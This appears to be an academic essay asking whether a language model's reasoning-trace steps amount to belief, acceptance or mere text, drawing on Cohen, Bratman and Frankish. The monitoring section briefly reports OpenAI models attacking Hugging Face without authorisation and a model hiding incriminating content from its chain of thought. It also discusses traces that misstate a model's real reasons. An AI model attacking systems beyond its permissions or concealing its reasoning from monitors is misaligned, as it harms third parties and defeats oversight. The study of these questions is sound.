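# Acceptance and premising policies as a model of commitment in language model reasoning traces

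## Reasoning traces and the question of commitment

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps make up its reasoning trace, often called a "chain of thought" in the technical literature. A trace contains claims, such as the result of a sum or a guess about what the user wants, and those claims become part of the model's input for each later step. Philosophers who study human reasoning distinguish several things a person can do with a claim, such as believing it, taking it as a premise while doubting it, or supposing it briefly to see what follows. It is an open question whether a language model does any of these things when it writes a claim, and the answer affects how much a reader can learn from a trace.

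Suppose a group buys 24 tickets at 17 euros each and has a voucher worth 8 euros. Someone asks a reasoning model what the group has to pay. The trace has two lines, "24 × 17 = 408" and then "408 − 8 = 400", and the model answers 400 euros.

The arithmetic is correct and unremarkable, but it is hard to say what the model did when it wrote the first line. It may have formed a belief that 24 tickets cost 408 euros, or it may have adopted 408 as a premise for working out the bill. It may also have only produced characters that made other characters likely.

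### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical disputes about these systems, write the quantity as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

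that is, the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. A program then picks one token, usually by a random draw in which likelier tokens come up more often. It appends the token to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model, which computes a fresh distribution for the next position. A trace of several thousand tokens comes from several thousand rounds of this.

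In the ticket example, the trace at one point reads "24 × 17 =". The context, which is all the text the model has as input, then consists of the question and the trace so far. A competent model gives "408" a high probability and wrong numbers such as 418 a small one. Once the model samples 408, that number becomes part of the context, and every later distribution is conditional on it. If the model had sampled 418 instead, it would have continued from a text containing 418. It might then have written "418 − 8 = 410", or gone back and corrected the product.

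*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes how a language model predicts the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so anything relevant to the next token has to reach that vector. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones.

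A result from the model's top layers can get back to the bottom layers only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token as input. Writing is therefore part of how the model carries out a long calculation. Millière and Buckner note that a trace lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in one pass through its layers.

This still doesn't show which part of the context the model used. When the model writes "408" for the second time, attention can draw on the 408 in the first line. It can also draw on the 24 and the 17 in the question, from which the model could compute the product again. Conditioning makes the claim available to every later step, but that alone doesn't show that the model has committed itself to the claim.

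Two newer designs affect how much of a model's processing is written down and how long the written text remains an input. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that OpenAI built part of its GPT-6 Astra model as a "looped" transformer. Such a model sends tokens through the same block of layers several times without producing text between passes, so some of its processing is not written down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn also describes a technique called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning and discards many of the tokens in between. A written claim then stops being an input once it drops out of the retained text, unless the model has repeated it.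 Neither design makes much difference for two lines of arithmetic, but either may matter a good deal for a trace of fifty thousand tokens.

### How training produces long traces

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The trained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further to adapt it for use. For reasoning models, this further training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely.

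The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave a detailed account of the method. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate. For each question the model produced 16 outputs, each with a trace and a final answer. A set of rules then scored every output for a correct answer and for putting the trace and the answer between the required markers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each output's reward r with the rewards of the other outputs to the same question:

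A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The number A is the output's "advantage". Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, within limits on how far one update can move the model. (The "policy" in the algorithm's name is the model's whole distribution over outputs. It has nothing to do with a policy of using some claim as a premise.)

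Suppose the ticket question were in the training set, all 16 outputs had the right format, and 12 ended in 400 while 4 did not. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct output then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The advantage applies to the whole output, so training strengthens the lines in a successful trace that contributed nothing to the answer as well as the useful ones. An output that contained "24 × 17 = 418" but still ended in 400 would get the same advantage as the correct trace.

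DeepSeek's researchers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover. They report that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Over the same period, its responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checks and alternative approaches.

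The word "wait" also suddenly became more frequent during R1-Zero's training. In one trace, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", called this an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. A person who wrote this would be taking something back. But R1-Zero developed the habit under a reward that checked the final answer and the format, so the wording is weak evidence about whether the model was doing so.

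Some of what makes traces from R1, the released model, sound like a person thinking is there for readers. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers trained R1 on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style and rewarded it for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable traces.

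According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers still train specialist models by fine-tuning followed by the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but have replaced a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs or probabilities of others. They also train three levels of reasoning effort, each with a different length penalty and context window. The length of a trace therefore depends partly on the effort setting, and a long trace doesn't necessarily mean that the problem was hard.

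### Belief, premise or text

Accepting a claim, in the sense used here, means taking it as a premise for deciding what to do or think, whether or not one believes it. Frankish (2004), in *Superbelief and the supermind*, imagines a lawyer called Ally who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent, without believing it. She plans the defence on the premise that he did not take the money, so she looks for who else had access to the safe. If a friend asked her over dinner whether he did it, she might decline to say no. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, calls the lawyer the standard example in this literature, and in his version she believes the client is guilty.

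If the model believes the first line of the trace, that 24 tickets at 17 euros cost 408 euros, we would expect the belief to affect its responses outside this trace, for example when a user in another conversation proposes 418. If the model has only accepted 408 as a premise, we would expect it to use 408 in calculating this bill, whatever it does elsewhere. On Frankish's view, a single state can be both belief and acceptance, because one kind of human belief, which he calls superbelief, is a policy of using a claim as a premise.

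On the text-only reading, the model has done neither. It has produced a sentence that affects later words, without committing itself to anything. This reading is less crude than it may sound, because it is compatible with all of the account of token generation above, including the influence of the first line on the second. On this reading, that influence does not amount to an attitude towards the claim.

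Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether these systems produce text mechanically, as a parrot or a printer might, or do something for reasons. He adds that neural mechanisms produce human utterances too, so the presence of a mechanism cannot settle the question. The training objective cannot settle it either. Millière and Buckner call the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens the "redescription fallacy". Later training optimises the model for other things, and the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures that track the truth at least some of the time.

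These replies refute a bad argument for the text-only reading, but they are not evidence for belief or acceptance. A defender of the text-only reading can agree with all of them and still ask what the model does with "408" beyond being influenced by it.

Machine-learning researchers often use the word "commitment" in a different sense. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), for instance, it refers to the point in a trace after which the model's final answer hardly changes, even if the model goes on hedging and checking. "Answer settling" is a clearer name for that. A model could settle on 400 as its answer before writing any line about 408, and it could also adopt 408 as a premise while the answer was still open.

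### Why it matters to someone who reads traces

The first line of the ticket calculation can be correct without being the model's reason for the second. An auditor will naturally read it as the reason, and so assume that the answer of 400 depends on the 408 and that a mistake in the product would put the bill in doubt. If the model in fact reached 400 another way, the auditor has learned nothing from the line about where the answer came from. Millière and Buckner warn that this can happen. When a person writes a proof on paper, each written step is a key part of the input to the next, but they cite evidence that this need not hold for reasoning models. In some of the experiments they cite, models trained on invalid or even nonsensical traces did better than models trained on sound ones.

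Misreading a model's reasoning about a bill for tickets does little harm, but Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more serious case, in which a model interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model could improperly use a candidate's race or gender and justify its recommendation on other grounds. An employer who believed the stated reasons were the real ones would miss the discrimination.

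Developers themselves rely on traces. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists chains of thought among the things the company monitors internally. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the trace. A separate problem is that a monitor who finds a plan or an assumption in a trace still has to judge whether the model was relying on it.

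When a reasoning model writes a claim and goes on from it, it may have adopted a policy of using that claim as a premise, or it may only have produced text. Deciding between these for a given trace requires an account of acceptance and superbelief in people, which can then be turned into a list of what a written step would have to do to qualify. The first test is whether the model put the claim forward as true or merely supposed it, since a supposition carries no lasting commitment. The second is whether later steps use the claim, which an experimenter can examine by changing the line to 418 and letting the model continue. A related check is whether the answer was already settled before the claim appeared. The next tests are whether the commitment lasts as the trace goes on and whether the model can openly withdraw it. The last and hardest question is what in a language model could keep such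 a policy in force from one token to the next.

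## Belief, acceptance and superbelief in Cohen, Bratman and Frankish

Ally, the lawyer, plans a defence on the premise that her client is innocent, though she doesn't believe it. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished this attitude, acceptance, from belief and gave the standard definition of it. Michael Bratman explained why a sensible person may accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. Keith Frankish then used Cohen's definition of acceptance to explain the kind of belief that people put into words.

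### Feeling that a claim is true and reasoning from it

Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, argued that epistemologists had concentrated too much on belief. He defined believing that p as being disposed, when you turn your mind to the matter, normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p. You can have this disposition while thinking about something else. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, which builds on Cohen's book, says he has believed for years that an outline helps one to see the structure of an article, though he seldom thinks about it. Cohen also allows that a believer may consider whether p without having the feeling, for instance because they have trouble remembering p or need to concentrate on something else.

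To accept that p, by contrast, is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". The person uses p as a premise when she reasons and makes decisions in a given context, and she can do this without feeling that p is true. In *The premising machine*, Frankish (2004) takes this definition to mean that a person who accepts a claim makes a behavioural commitment to a policy of action.

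Cohen holds that belief is involuntary and acceptance voluntary. Alston says he cannot decide to believe that the Blue Jays, a baseball team, will win the pennant, and that nothing he could do would reliably make him believe it. He can decide to accept something, but only within limits. In one of his examples, the captain of the defence in American football has to guess the other side's next play. A run into the middle of the line seems most likely, so he accepts that this is coming and positions his players accordingly. He does not believe it, because he knows how unpredictable quarterbacks are. But he could not have accepted that the quarterback would run the wrong way, because he can choose only among the options he takes seriously. One of those options is to accept nothing yet.

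Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, whereas acceptance is all-or-nothing, because in a given context p is either among a person's premises or not.

Under Cohen's rule, a person who accepts p₁, …, pₙ and sees that together they entail q also accepts q. Suppose the organiser of the group outing works out the ticket bill on paper. She accepts that 24 tickets cost 408 euros and that the voucher takes off 8, and she sees that the group therefore owes 400 euros. She must then accept that total or give up one of the premises, even if 400 strikes her as too much. Belief obeys no such rule, because a person can feel that each premise is true without feeling that the conclusion is. The rule covers only consequences the person sees, so someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without accepting every theorem.

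Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has read gossip about the defendant may be unable to stop feeling that he is guilty. She can still keep the gossip out of her premises and vote on the evidence presented in court.

Alston thinks Cohen makes belief too thin. He lists six things that a person who believes p tends to do:

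- answer yes when someone asks whether p;
- feel that p is the case when she considers it;
- believe what she takes to follow from p;
- use p as a premise where this is appropriate;
- be surprised if she learns that p is false;
- act in ways that would suit p's being true, given her goals and other beliefs.

In Alston's view, accepting p brings nearly the same tendencies as believing it, apart from the feeling that p is true. Cohen holds that only what a person accepts can serve as a premise, so on his account anyone who reasons from something she believes must also accept it. On Alston's account, a firm believer gains nothing by also accepting p, although acceptance can support a weak belief.

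This disagreement limits what an observer can conclude from watching someone reason from a claim. Cohen's view implies that the reasoner accepts the claim, whereas Alston's allows that she may accept it or simply believe it, and the two differ mainly in a feeling that the observer cannot see. The best outward clue is that firm believers tend to rely on a claim with less hesitation.

The two do agree that accepting must have a lasting effect. Alston treats acceptance as a mental act that happens at a particular time, but he adds that the act would be pointless if it produced no policy. Someone who accepted the doctrines of a religion and promptly forgot them would have no basis for a religious life.

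### Accepting a claim for one purpose and not another

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that the usual picture of practical reasoning, in which people pursue what they want in light of what they believe, leaves out some of the attitudes that guide decisions. He begins the essay's 1999 reprint with the premise that people have limited resources and need to coordinate with others and with themselves over time. They therefore make partial plans and fill in the details later. Their plans have to be consistent with each other and with their beliefs, which rules out some options before they weigh the rest.

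Bratman has in mind cases like planning on the highest cost estimate. Suppose a couple want to add two floors to the back of their house. They have 75,000 euros, and the builder can only tell them that the work will cost between 60,000 and 80,000, most likely about 68,000. They have to decide now whether to build both floors or start with one. They plan on a cost of 80,000, conclude that they cannot afford both floors, and order one.

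The couple do not believe that the full job would cost 80,000. If a friend ran a sweepstake on the final bill, they would bet on something close to 68,000. But running out of money with the roof off would be much worse for them than having some savings left over, and a single figure is easier to plan with than a range. Bratman claims that practical pressures like these can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another, even where it is just as relevant. What a person accepts in a context may also omit some of what she believes. The couple still think 68,000 is the best guess, but they leave it out of their planning.

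Belief does not normally vary with the setting in this way. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, observes that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun and not to believe it on Thursdays. Soter also notes that several philosophers disagree. They hold that a person stores beliefs in separate fragments, so what she believes can vary with the situation, but they don't seem to think that she chooses the variation. So if someone relies on a claim in one setting and ignores it in another, she may have accepted it for a purpose, or she may believe it but it didn't come to mind in the second setting.

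Bratman also denies that acceptance in a context is merely supposition or pretence, as the building example illustrates. The couple signed a contract based on the figure of 80,000. If they had only supposed that the cost was 80,000, they would have worked out what followed and then dropped the figure, with the decision still to make. If they had been pretending, perhaps to get a better price, they might have told the builder that money was tight while privately planning both floors using a figure of 68,000. The figure of 80,000 would then have affected what they told the builder but not their own deliberation.

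Cohen calls acceptance a policy, whereas Bratman describes it as taking a claim for granted in a context. But Bratman's wider theory of intention gives the word "policy" a clear sense, because it treats a policy as a general intention. An intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives is a policy, while an intention to wear one on tomorrow's drive concerns a single occasion. Because a policy is an intention, it has to fit with the person's other plans, and she does not normally reconsider it each time she gets into the car. The couple's acceptance has this general form if they go on to use 80,000 when they choose windows, talk to the bank and decide about a holiday. If they used the figure for only one calculation, their acceptance would be hard to call a policy.

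### Two kinds of belief

Cohen and Bratman distinguish accepting a claim from believing it. Frankish (2004) argues in *Mind and Supermind* that this distinction holds for only one of the two types of mental state we call belief. A person's basic beliefs come in degrees and form without any decision. They show in her behavior, and she need not be conscious of them or able to put them into words. Superbeliefs are conscious and all-or-nothing. A person can form one by making up her mind, usually in language.

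Ronald de Sousa and Daniel Dennett had already made a similar distinction. De Sousa suggested in 1971 that people have an "epistemic lust", a craving for something they can endorse without qualification, which leads them to bet all-out on the truth of claims. Frankish (2009), in *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief*, presents this as an early version of the view that belief is a disposition to assert. Dennett followed de Sousa in treating belief as the less intellectual state, which humans share with other animals, and called the verbal one "opinion". A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl, but only a creature with language can have an opinion, because that involves taking an attitude to a sentence, typically one it rehearses silently. Dennett used the distinction to explain weakness of will. A smoker may hold the opinion that he should stop while the pattern of his actions implies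 he believes something else.

Dennett's opinions are also policies, but only of linguistic action. According to Toribio's review of *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish's superbeliefs include commitments to think and act as well as to assert.

On Mark Kaplan's "assertion view", you believe P if you would prefer to assert P when your only aim was to assert the truth about P and your only options were to assert P, assert not-P or do neither. Frankish objects that this ties belief to a single kind of action, when we ordinarily expect beliefs to play a part in all sorts of reasoning and decisions. People sometimes endorse a claim in words without taking it to heart or acting on it. Frankish would call that a form of belief if pressed, but not the ordinary kind. On his view, someone can sincerely assert a claim and still lack the superbelief.

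It would not help to identify belief with a disposition to act as if the claim were true. Suppose someone's credence in p is about 0.5. He would take a bet that costs 1 pound and returns 10 if p is true, but refuse one that costs 10 pounds and returns 1. He acts as if p is true when he takes the first bet and as if it is false when he refuses the second, but his view of p has not changed.

### Belief as a premising policy

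Frankish proposes that a superbelief is a premising policy. A person who adopts p as a premise commits herself to using it in her conscious reasoning, according to whatever rules of inference she accepts. She also commits herself to taking any claim the reasoning leads to as a further premise, and to performing any action it calls for or forming an intention to do so. The commitment lasts only as long as she accepts p, and she can repudiate it if it leads to unacceptable results. Frankish compares adopting a premise to making a promise, since the act both announces the commitment and creates it, though people usually adopt premises silently.

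A person with a policy of doing something does it because she regards herself as having embarked on that course and highly values sticking to it. Regular behaviour is not enough, as in Frankish's example of someone who is disposed to eat chocolate biscuits at regular intervals because he wants one each time. We adopt policies for some long-term benefit, but we cannot always keep that benefit in mind, so Frankish thinks the immediate motive for following them is usually a general desire to honour whatever policies we have adopted.

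A superbelief that p therefore rests on two basic states:

- a high degree of confidence that one has embarked on a policy of using p as a premise;
- a strong desire to stick to that policy.

The person need not be conscious of either state. When she reasons, she thinks about tickets and vouchers, not her policies. Together the two states are enough for the superbelief to exist, and Frankish says that they "realise" it. Unlike the superbelief, which is about p, the supporting belief is about the person's own commitment. Having a superbelief is therefore demanding on Frankish's account, because the person must in some way keep track of what she has committed herself to.

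So far this describes acceptance in general, which includes Ally's policy of treating her client as innocent. Frankish adds two conditions to separate superbelief from acceptance without belief, which he calls non-doxastic acceptance. The first is that the policy must not be confined to particular contexts. Ally's policy fails this condition because she drops her premise when she leaves work. The second is that the person must be willing to use the claim in deliberations where she attaches "an overridingly high desirability to taking only truths as premises". Frankish calls these deliberations "truth-critical with respect to premises" and gives the example of theoretical inquiries in which false conclusions carry large penalties.

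Frankish needs the extra condition to exclude cases like that of a very insecure man who accepts, on therapeutic grounds, that he is capable and successful, and uses this as a premise in every area of his life. His policy isn't restricted to particular contexts, yet he doesn't really believe the claim. According to Frankish, this shows in his unwillingness to rely on it when it is essential to reason only from truths. His therapeutic reason for adopting the premise doesn't disqualify it as a belief, since we don't generally refuse to call a state a belief because it came about in an odd way.

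The organiser's sum illustrates the same condition. Suppose she uses 408 when she tells her friends roughly what to bring and when she plans the rest of the day's spending. The club's treasurer then asks her for a figure that has to be right, and she won't give 408 until she has checked it. She has accepted 408, perhaps for all everyday purposes, but does not yet superbelieve it.

Frankish (1998) argued that forming a premising policy typically involves certain linguistic operations, and concluded that natural language has at least a limited role in thought itself. In a more recent essay, he argues that language models have only a limited range of mental states, and describes the "super" kind of belief as a linguistically mediated commitment unique to humans. Language seems to be needed for a practical reason. To apply a rule of inference deliberately, a person has to know which premise she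 is applying it to, and a sentence lets her identify it. Toribio adds that she also needs skills for thinking about thoughts and words, so that she can take up attitudes to her inner sentences and manipulate them in a chain of reasoning. Having the sentence does not by itself give her these skills or the commitment.

### One order in a restaurant

Frankish has to answer what he calls, following Kaplan, the Bayesian challenge. In Bayesian decision theory, a rational agent assigns a probability and a value to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies them, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. The calculation does not use all-or-nothing beliefs, so it is not obvious how it could be rational to act on them.

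Frankish replies with an example. He is in his favourite Chinese restaurant and has just asked for spring rolls, when he consciously recalls that they are high in fat and that he wants to eat less fat. He works out that this calls for a different order and asks for something else. The obvious explanation cites a superbelief and a goal. He believes that spring rolls are fatty, he wants to cut down on fat, and so he changes his order. (A goal, on this account, is a policy of the same kind as a premise.)

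Basic states provide a further explanation. After reasoning, he becomes highly confident that his policies call for changing the order. He strongly desires to do what they call for, so changing the order is now the most desirable option and he takes it.

Some invented numbers make the relation clearer. Let the pleasure of spring rolls be worth 3 to him and the pleasure of soup 2, and let it be worth another 4 to do what his policies require. Before he recalls anything about fat, his credence that they require soup is only 0.05:

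soup: 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2  spring rolls: 3

After he has recalled the premise and the goal and drawn the conclusion, his credence is 0.95:

soup: 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8  spring rolls: 3

His conscious reasoning changes his action by changing what he is confident his policies require. His basic states then produce the new order in the ordinary way. He acts on an all-or-nothing belief without breaking any Bayesian rule, because respecting that belief is one of the things he values. Sums like these describe the pattern that the brain's non-conscious processes follow, but Frankish does not claim that the brain carries them out.

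Frankish argues that the explanation in terms of basic states does not make the other redundant. He compares the two to the physical and psychological explanations of a single action, which do not compete because they belong to different levels. He admits that it is counterintuitive to explain a change of order by beliefs about premising policies, but he thinks we overlook such beliefs because they are not conscious and a simpler explanation is always available. Plenty of behaviour has only the basic explanation, as when a person ducks an object flying at her head without consulting any premises.

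A high credence in p would already lead someone to act as though p were true in most circumstances. Frankish argues that premising policies are still useful because they give us some personal control over our thinking. We can choose a problem unrelated to what we are about to do, decide which claims to endorse, and examine and improve our rules of reasoning.

### Belief without certainty

Frankish believes that his grandmother was born on the 3rd of August. He isn't certain, since he may have misremembered or been misinformed. He would bet something on the date, but not much.

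People have beliefs about their grandmothers' birthdays, but almost nobody would stake everything they own on such a belief if they gained nothing by winning. This is hard to explain if belief is simply a credence of 1. If the stake is S and a person's credence is c, the expected value of the bet is −(1 − c) × S. With c = 1 this is zero, so she should be indifferent between taking the bet and leaving it. With any lower credence she should refuse.

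Defining belief as a credence above some threshold works little better. If the threshold is 0.9, two independent claims with a credence of 0.92 each count as beliefs, but their conjunction, with a credence of about 0.85, does not. A person could then believe each premise of an argument and have no reason to combine them, which would make most reasoning impossible. A rise in credence from 0.89 to 0.91 also need not noticeably change what someone does, whereas acquiring a new belief should.

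On Frankish's account, the organiser may have a credence of 0.97 that 24 tickets cost 408 euros and a separate credence of 0.99 that she has adopted this as a premise. The second credence contributes most to sustaining her policy. She also needs a high credence in the claim itself to rely on it rationally in truth-critical deliberations, though neither credence has to be 1.

Adopting a premise also doesn't mean acting on it in every situation. Frankish imagines that he has accepted that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to point it at a person he loves and pull the trigger without checking. He can reasonably decline to rely on his premise here and still keep the policy for other occasions. Such policies plausibly include exceptions for cases where relying on the premise would be dangerous or absurd. Frankish warns that making a habit of these exceptions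 would erode a person's commitment, but he does not say how many are too many. An observer who sees someone set a premise aside once can't tell from that alone whether she has abandoned it.

The account leaves a tension between two requirements of superbelief. A person must be prepared to combine the claims they use as premises, but must also have high confidence in them, and confidence usually falls as claims are combined. If ten independent claims each have a credence of 0.95, the credence that all ten are true is only about 0.6. Someone might therefore rely on each claim separately when the premises must be true, but refuse to rely on all ten at once. Frankish concludes that the everyday concept of belief is a "mongrel", part policy and part confidence. He counts this in favour of his description, since people do think both that they should stand by everything their beliefs imply and that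 it is reasonable to believe some of their beliefs are false. For formal work, he would drop the requirement of high confidence and use acceptance, relative to particular purposes and contexts. Acceptance also seems better suited to a long chain of reasoning, where a person may be committed to every step and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### Doubts about the division

Reviewers of *Mind and Supermind* questioned whether belief divides as neatly as Frankish claims. Toribio asks whether all conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing and all non-conscious ones graded, and thinks counterexamples will be easy to find. For example, a person can be consciously unsure whether she locked the door. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* similarly sees little reason to think that Frankish's many distinctions all divide belief into the same two psychological kinds.

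Toribio also complains that Frankish never explains exactly what it means for basic states to "realise" superbeliefs. The 2009 chapter partly answers this complaint by naming the states and explaining how they produce the disposition. It says little about how a person becomes confident that she has adopted a policy, or what happens if she is wrong.

These criticisms weaken the two-minds picture more than they weaken the idea of a premising policy. Even if conscious beliefs can be graded and the boundary is blurred, a person can still commit to reasoning from a claim, and we can still ask what that commitment involves and what sustains it. A reader who rejects Frankish's theory of belief can therefore keep his account of policies as an account of acceptance.

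### Accepting as holding a belief back

Soter offers a different account of acceptance. She is interested in cases where we sometimes seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something against the evidence. For example, loyalty may seem to require a man to believe that a friend accused of theft is innocent, even though the evidence against the friend is strong. But beliefs respond to evidence more or less automatically, and the man cannot believe at will. Soter suggests that he can instead accept that his friend is innocent.

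On her view, this involves more than adding a premise, because a belief normally guides inference, planning and action by default, without supervision. If the man believes that his friend is a thief, this will affect how he interprets a nervous remark and whether he lends him his keys. To accept that the friend is innocent, he has to prevent the belief from having these effects while still holding it, and reorganise his thinking around the claim he accepts. Soter calls this "cognitive gating" and argues that it uses the same mechanisms as emotion regulation, in which a person who is already angry can keep the anger from controlling what she says. *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, which applies this account to friendship, emphasises that such acceptance takes effort and self-control over time.

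A single case could involve both gating and a premising policy. The man may have a policy of reasoning from his friend's innocence, and gating may be how he carries it out when his beliefs support the opposite conclusion. But the two accounts disagree about what is central to accepting, and so about which cases count as acceptance. When the organiser works out that the tickets cost 408 euros, believes it and subtracts the voucher, Cohen would say that she has accepted that figure. Soter is interested in acceptance as an alternative to belief, and the organiser has no contrary belief to hold back.

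The difference matters in practice if the organiser knows that the tickets cost 408 but the treasurer tells her to budget on 418, to be on the safe side. On Frankish's account, she needs to keep track of her commitment to 418 and want to honour it. On Soter's, she also needs to stop 408 from guiding her calculations. If she is tired or in a hurry, her likely mistake is to use 408 again a few lines later without deciding to.

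## What a written step must do to count as a premising policy

Once a model has written "24 × 17 = 408", that line changes the probability of everything it may write next. This influence alone does not make the line a commitment, because every token in the context has an influence, including tokens that make no claim.

### Why influence on later text is not enough

Text can change the probabilities of later tokens without committing the model to anything. Every token in the context affects each new distribution, so if the person asking about the tickets had typed "tickest", the misspelling would change the probabilities, if only slightly. But a typo makes no claim that the model could be committed to.

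Requiring a written step to have a large influence on later text isn't enough to identify a premising policy. If we change the first line to "24 × 17 = 408.00", the model will very likely write the total as "400.00". To use invented numbers, the probability that ".00" follows "400" might rise from 0.02 to 0.95. If we instead delete the original line, a capable model can still work out the bill from the question, so the probability that it answers 400 might only fall from 0.99 to 0.97. Measured by influence, the model is far more committed to two decimal places than to the price of the tickets.

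People can also be influenced by a claim without accepting it. Gossip may sway Cohen's juror even while she keeps it out of her premises. Using a claim as a premise also involves more than a shift in probabilities. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, describes believing something as taking it to be settled. Suppose the organiser has a credence of 0.9 that the tickets cost 408 euros and 0.1 that they cost 418. If she calculates with those credences and subtracts the 8-euro voucher, she expects to pay 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 410 = 401 euros. If she takes 408 as settled, she subtracts the voucher from 408 and gets 400, without using 418 at all.

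### Three versions of the text-only reading

The claim that the model has only produced text can mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

On the influence version, "408" influences later words just as "tickest" does. A defender of this version expects the total to change to 410 if an experimenter changes the first line to 418. Answering them requires showing that the influence depends on what the line means and would also hold in other situations.

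On the decoration version, the model reaches its answer in some other way and the written claim merely accompanies it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Zhou and Joachims (2023) on how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that do not reflect how the model works. This shows that decoration is possible, but not how often reasoning traces are decoration. This version is the easiest to test because, if it is true, changing the claim will not change the answer.

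On the imitation version, the trace copies the commitments expressed in human writing, but the model has no commitments of its own. Frankish defends a view of this kind. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It also told him that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that someone who wanted to see where he married should visit Berdychiv. Frankish thinks these answers justify attributing a basic belief to the system, since nothing else would let us predict them. But he attributes only one underlying desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

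Frankish argues that explicit reasoning in people depends on more basic abilities. A person has to decide, in light of her needs, which premises to endorse, which goals to pursue and whether to act on a conclusion. In his view, language models have no needs and lack these abilities, so when they seem to reason explicitly they are mimicking the reasoning in their training data.

Frankish was writing about chatbots, and reinforcement learning has since weakened part of his case. R1-Zero had no human solutions to copy during its reinforcement learning, so more than resemblance to human writing shaped its traces. Frankish also holds that people acquire their habits of explicit reasoning from their culture, so having learned to reason from human examples does not by itself set models apart. The objection has to be that people have something underlying those habits that models lack.

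### The conditions

Five conditions follow from the idea of a premising policy and from what Frankish says about how people adopt, keep and abandon one.

1. Later steps use the claim. In the ticket trace, the subtraction has to start from the 408 in the first line. If the model would have written 400 whatever number stood there, that counts against use.

2. They use it for its content. The model should reach the same total if the first line reads "the tickets come to four hundred and eight euros". It counts against this condition if rewording the claim changes the amount, or if only the layout of the line carries over.

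3. The use extends to occasions that have not arisen. If the user went on to ask what the group would owe without the voucher, the model should say 408. If it would use 408 for the subtraction but some other figure for that question, it has no policy.

4. The model can withdraw the claim for a reason, and withdrawing it ends its use. If the user writes that tickets actually cost 18 euros, the model should give up 408 and work from 432. Carrying on with 408 after retracting it would count against this condition, and so would dropping it for no reason.

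5. Something in the system keeps the policy in force. A model might arrive at 408 every time by multiplying 24 by 17 again, just as Frankish's biscuit eater has a biscuit every time because he wants one. If fresh calculation fully explains the repeated use, there is no policy.

Herrmann and Levinstein's account of what would count as a belief in a language model includes a requirement similar to the one about content. A method for identifying a model's beliefs should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". They had tested probes, which are small models that try to tell from a language model's internal state whether it takes a sentence to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added. They had apparently detected something that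 was only correlated with truth in the original sentences. An experimenter who always words a claim the same way could make the same mistake about a trace.

A single trace cannot show that a step meets the condition about new occasions. The ticket trace ends after one subtraction, which is compatible with both a policy of using the number and a single use of it. Telling these apart requires stopping the trace after the first line and trying several different continuations.

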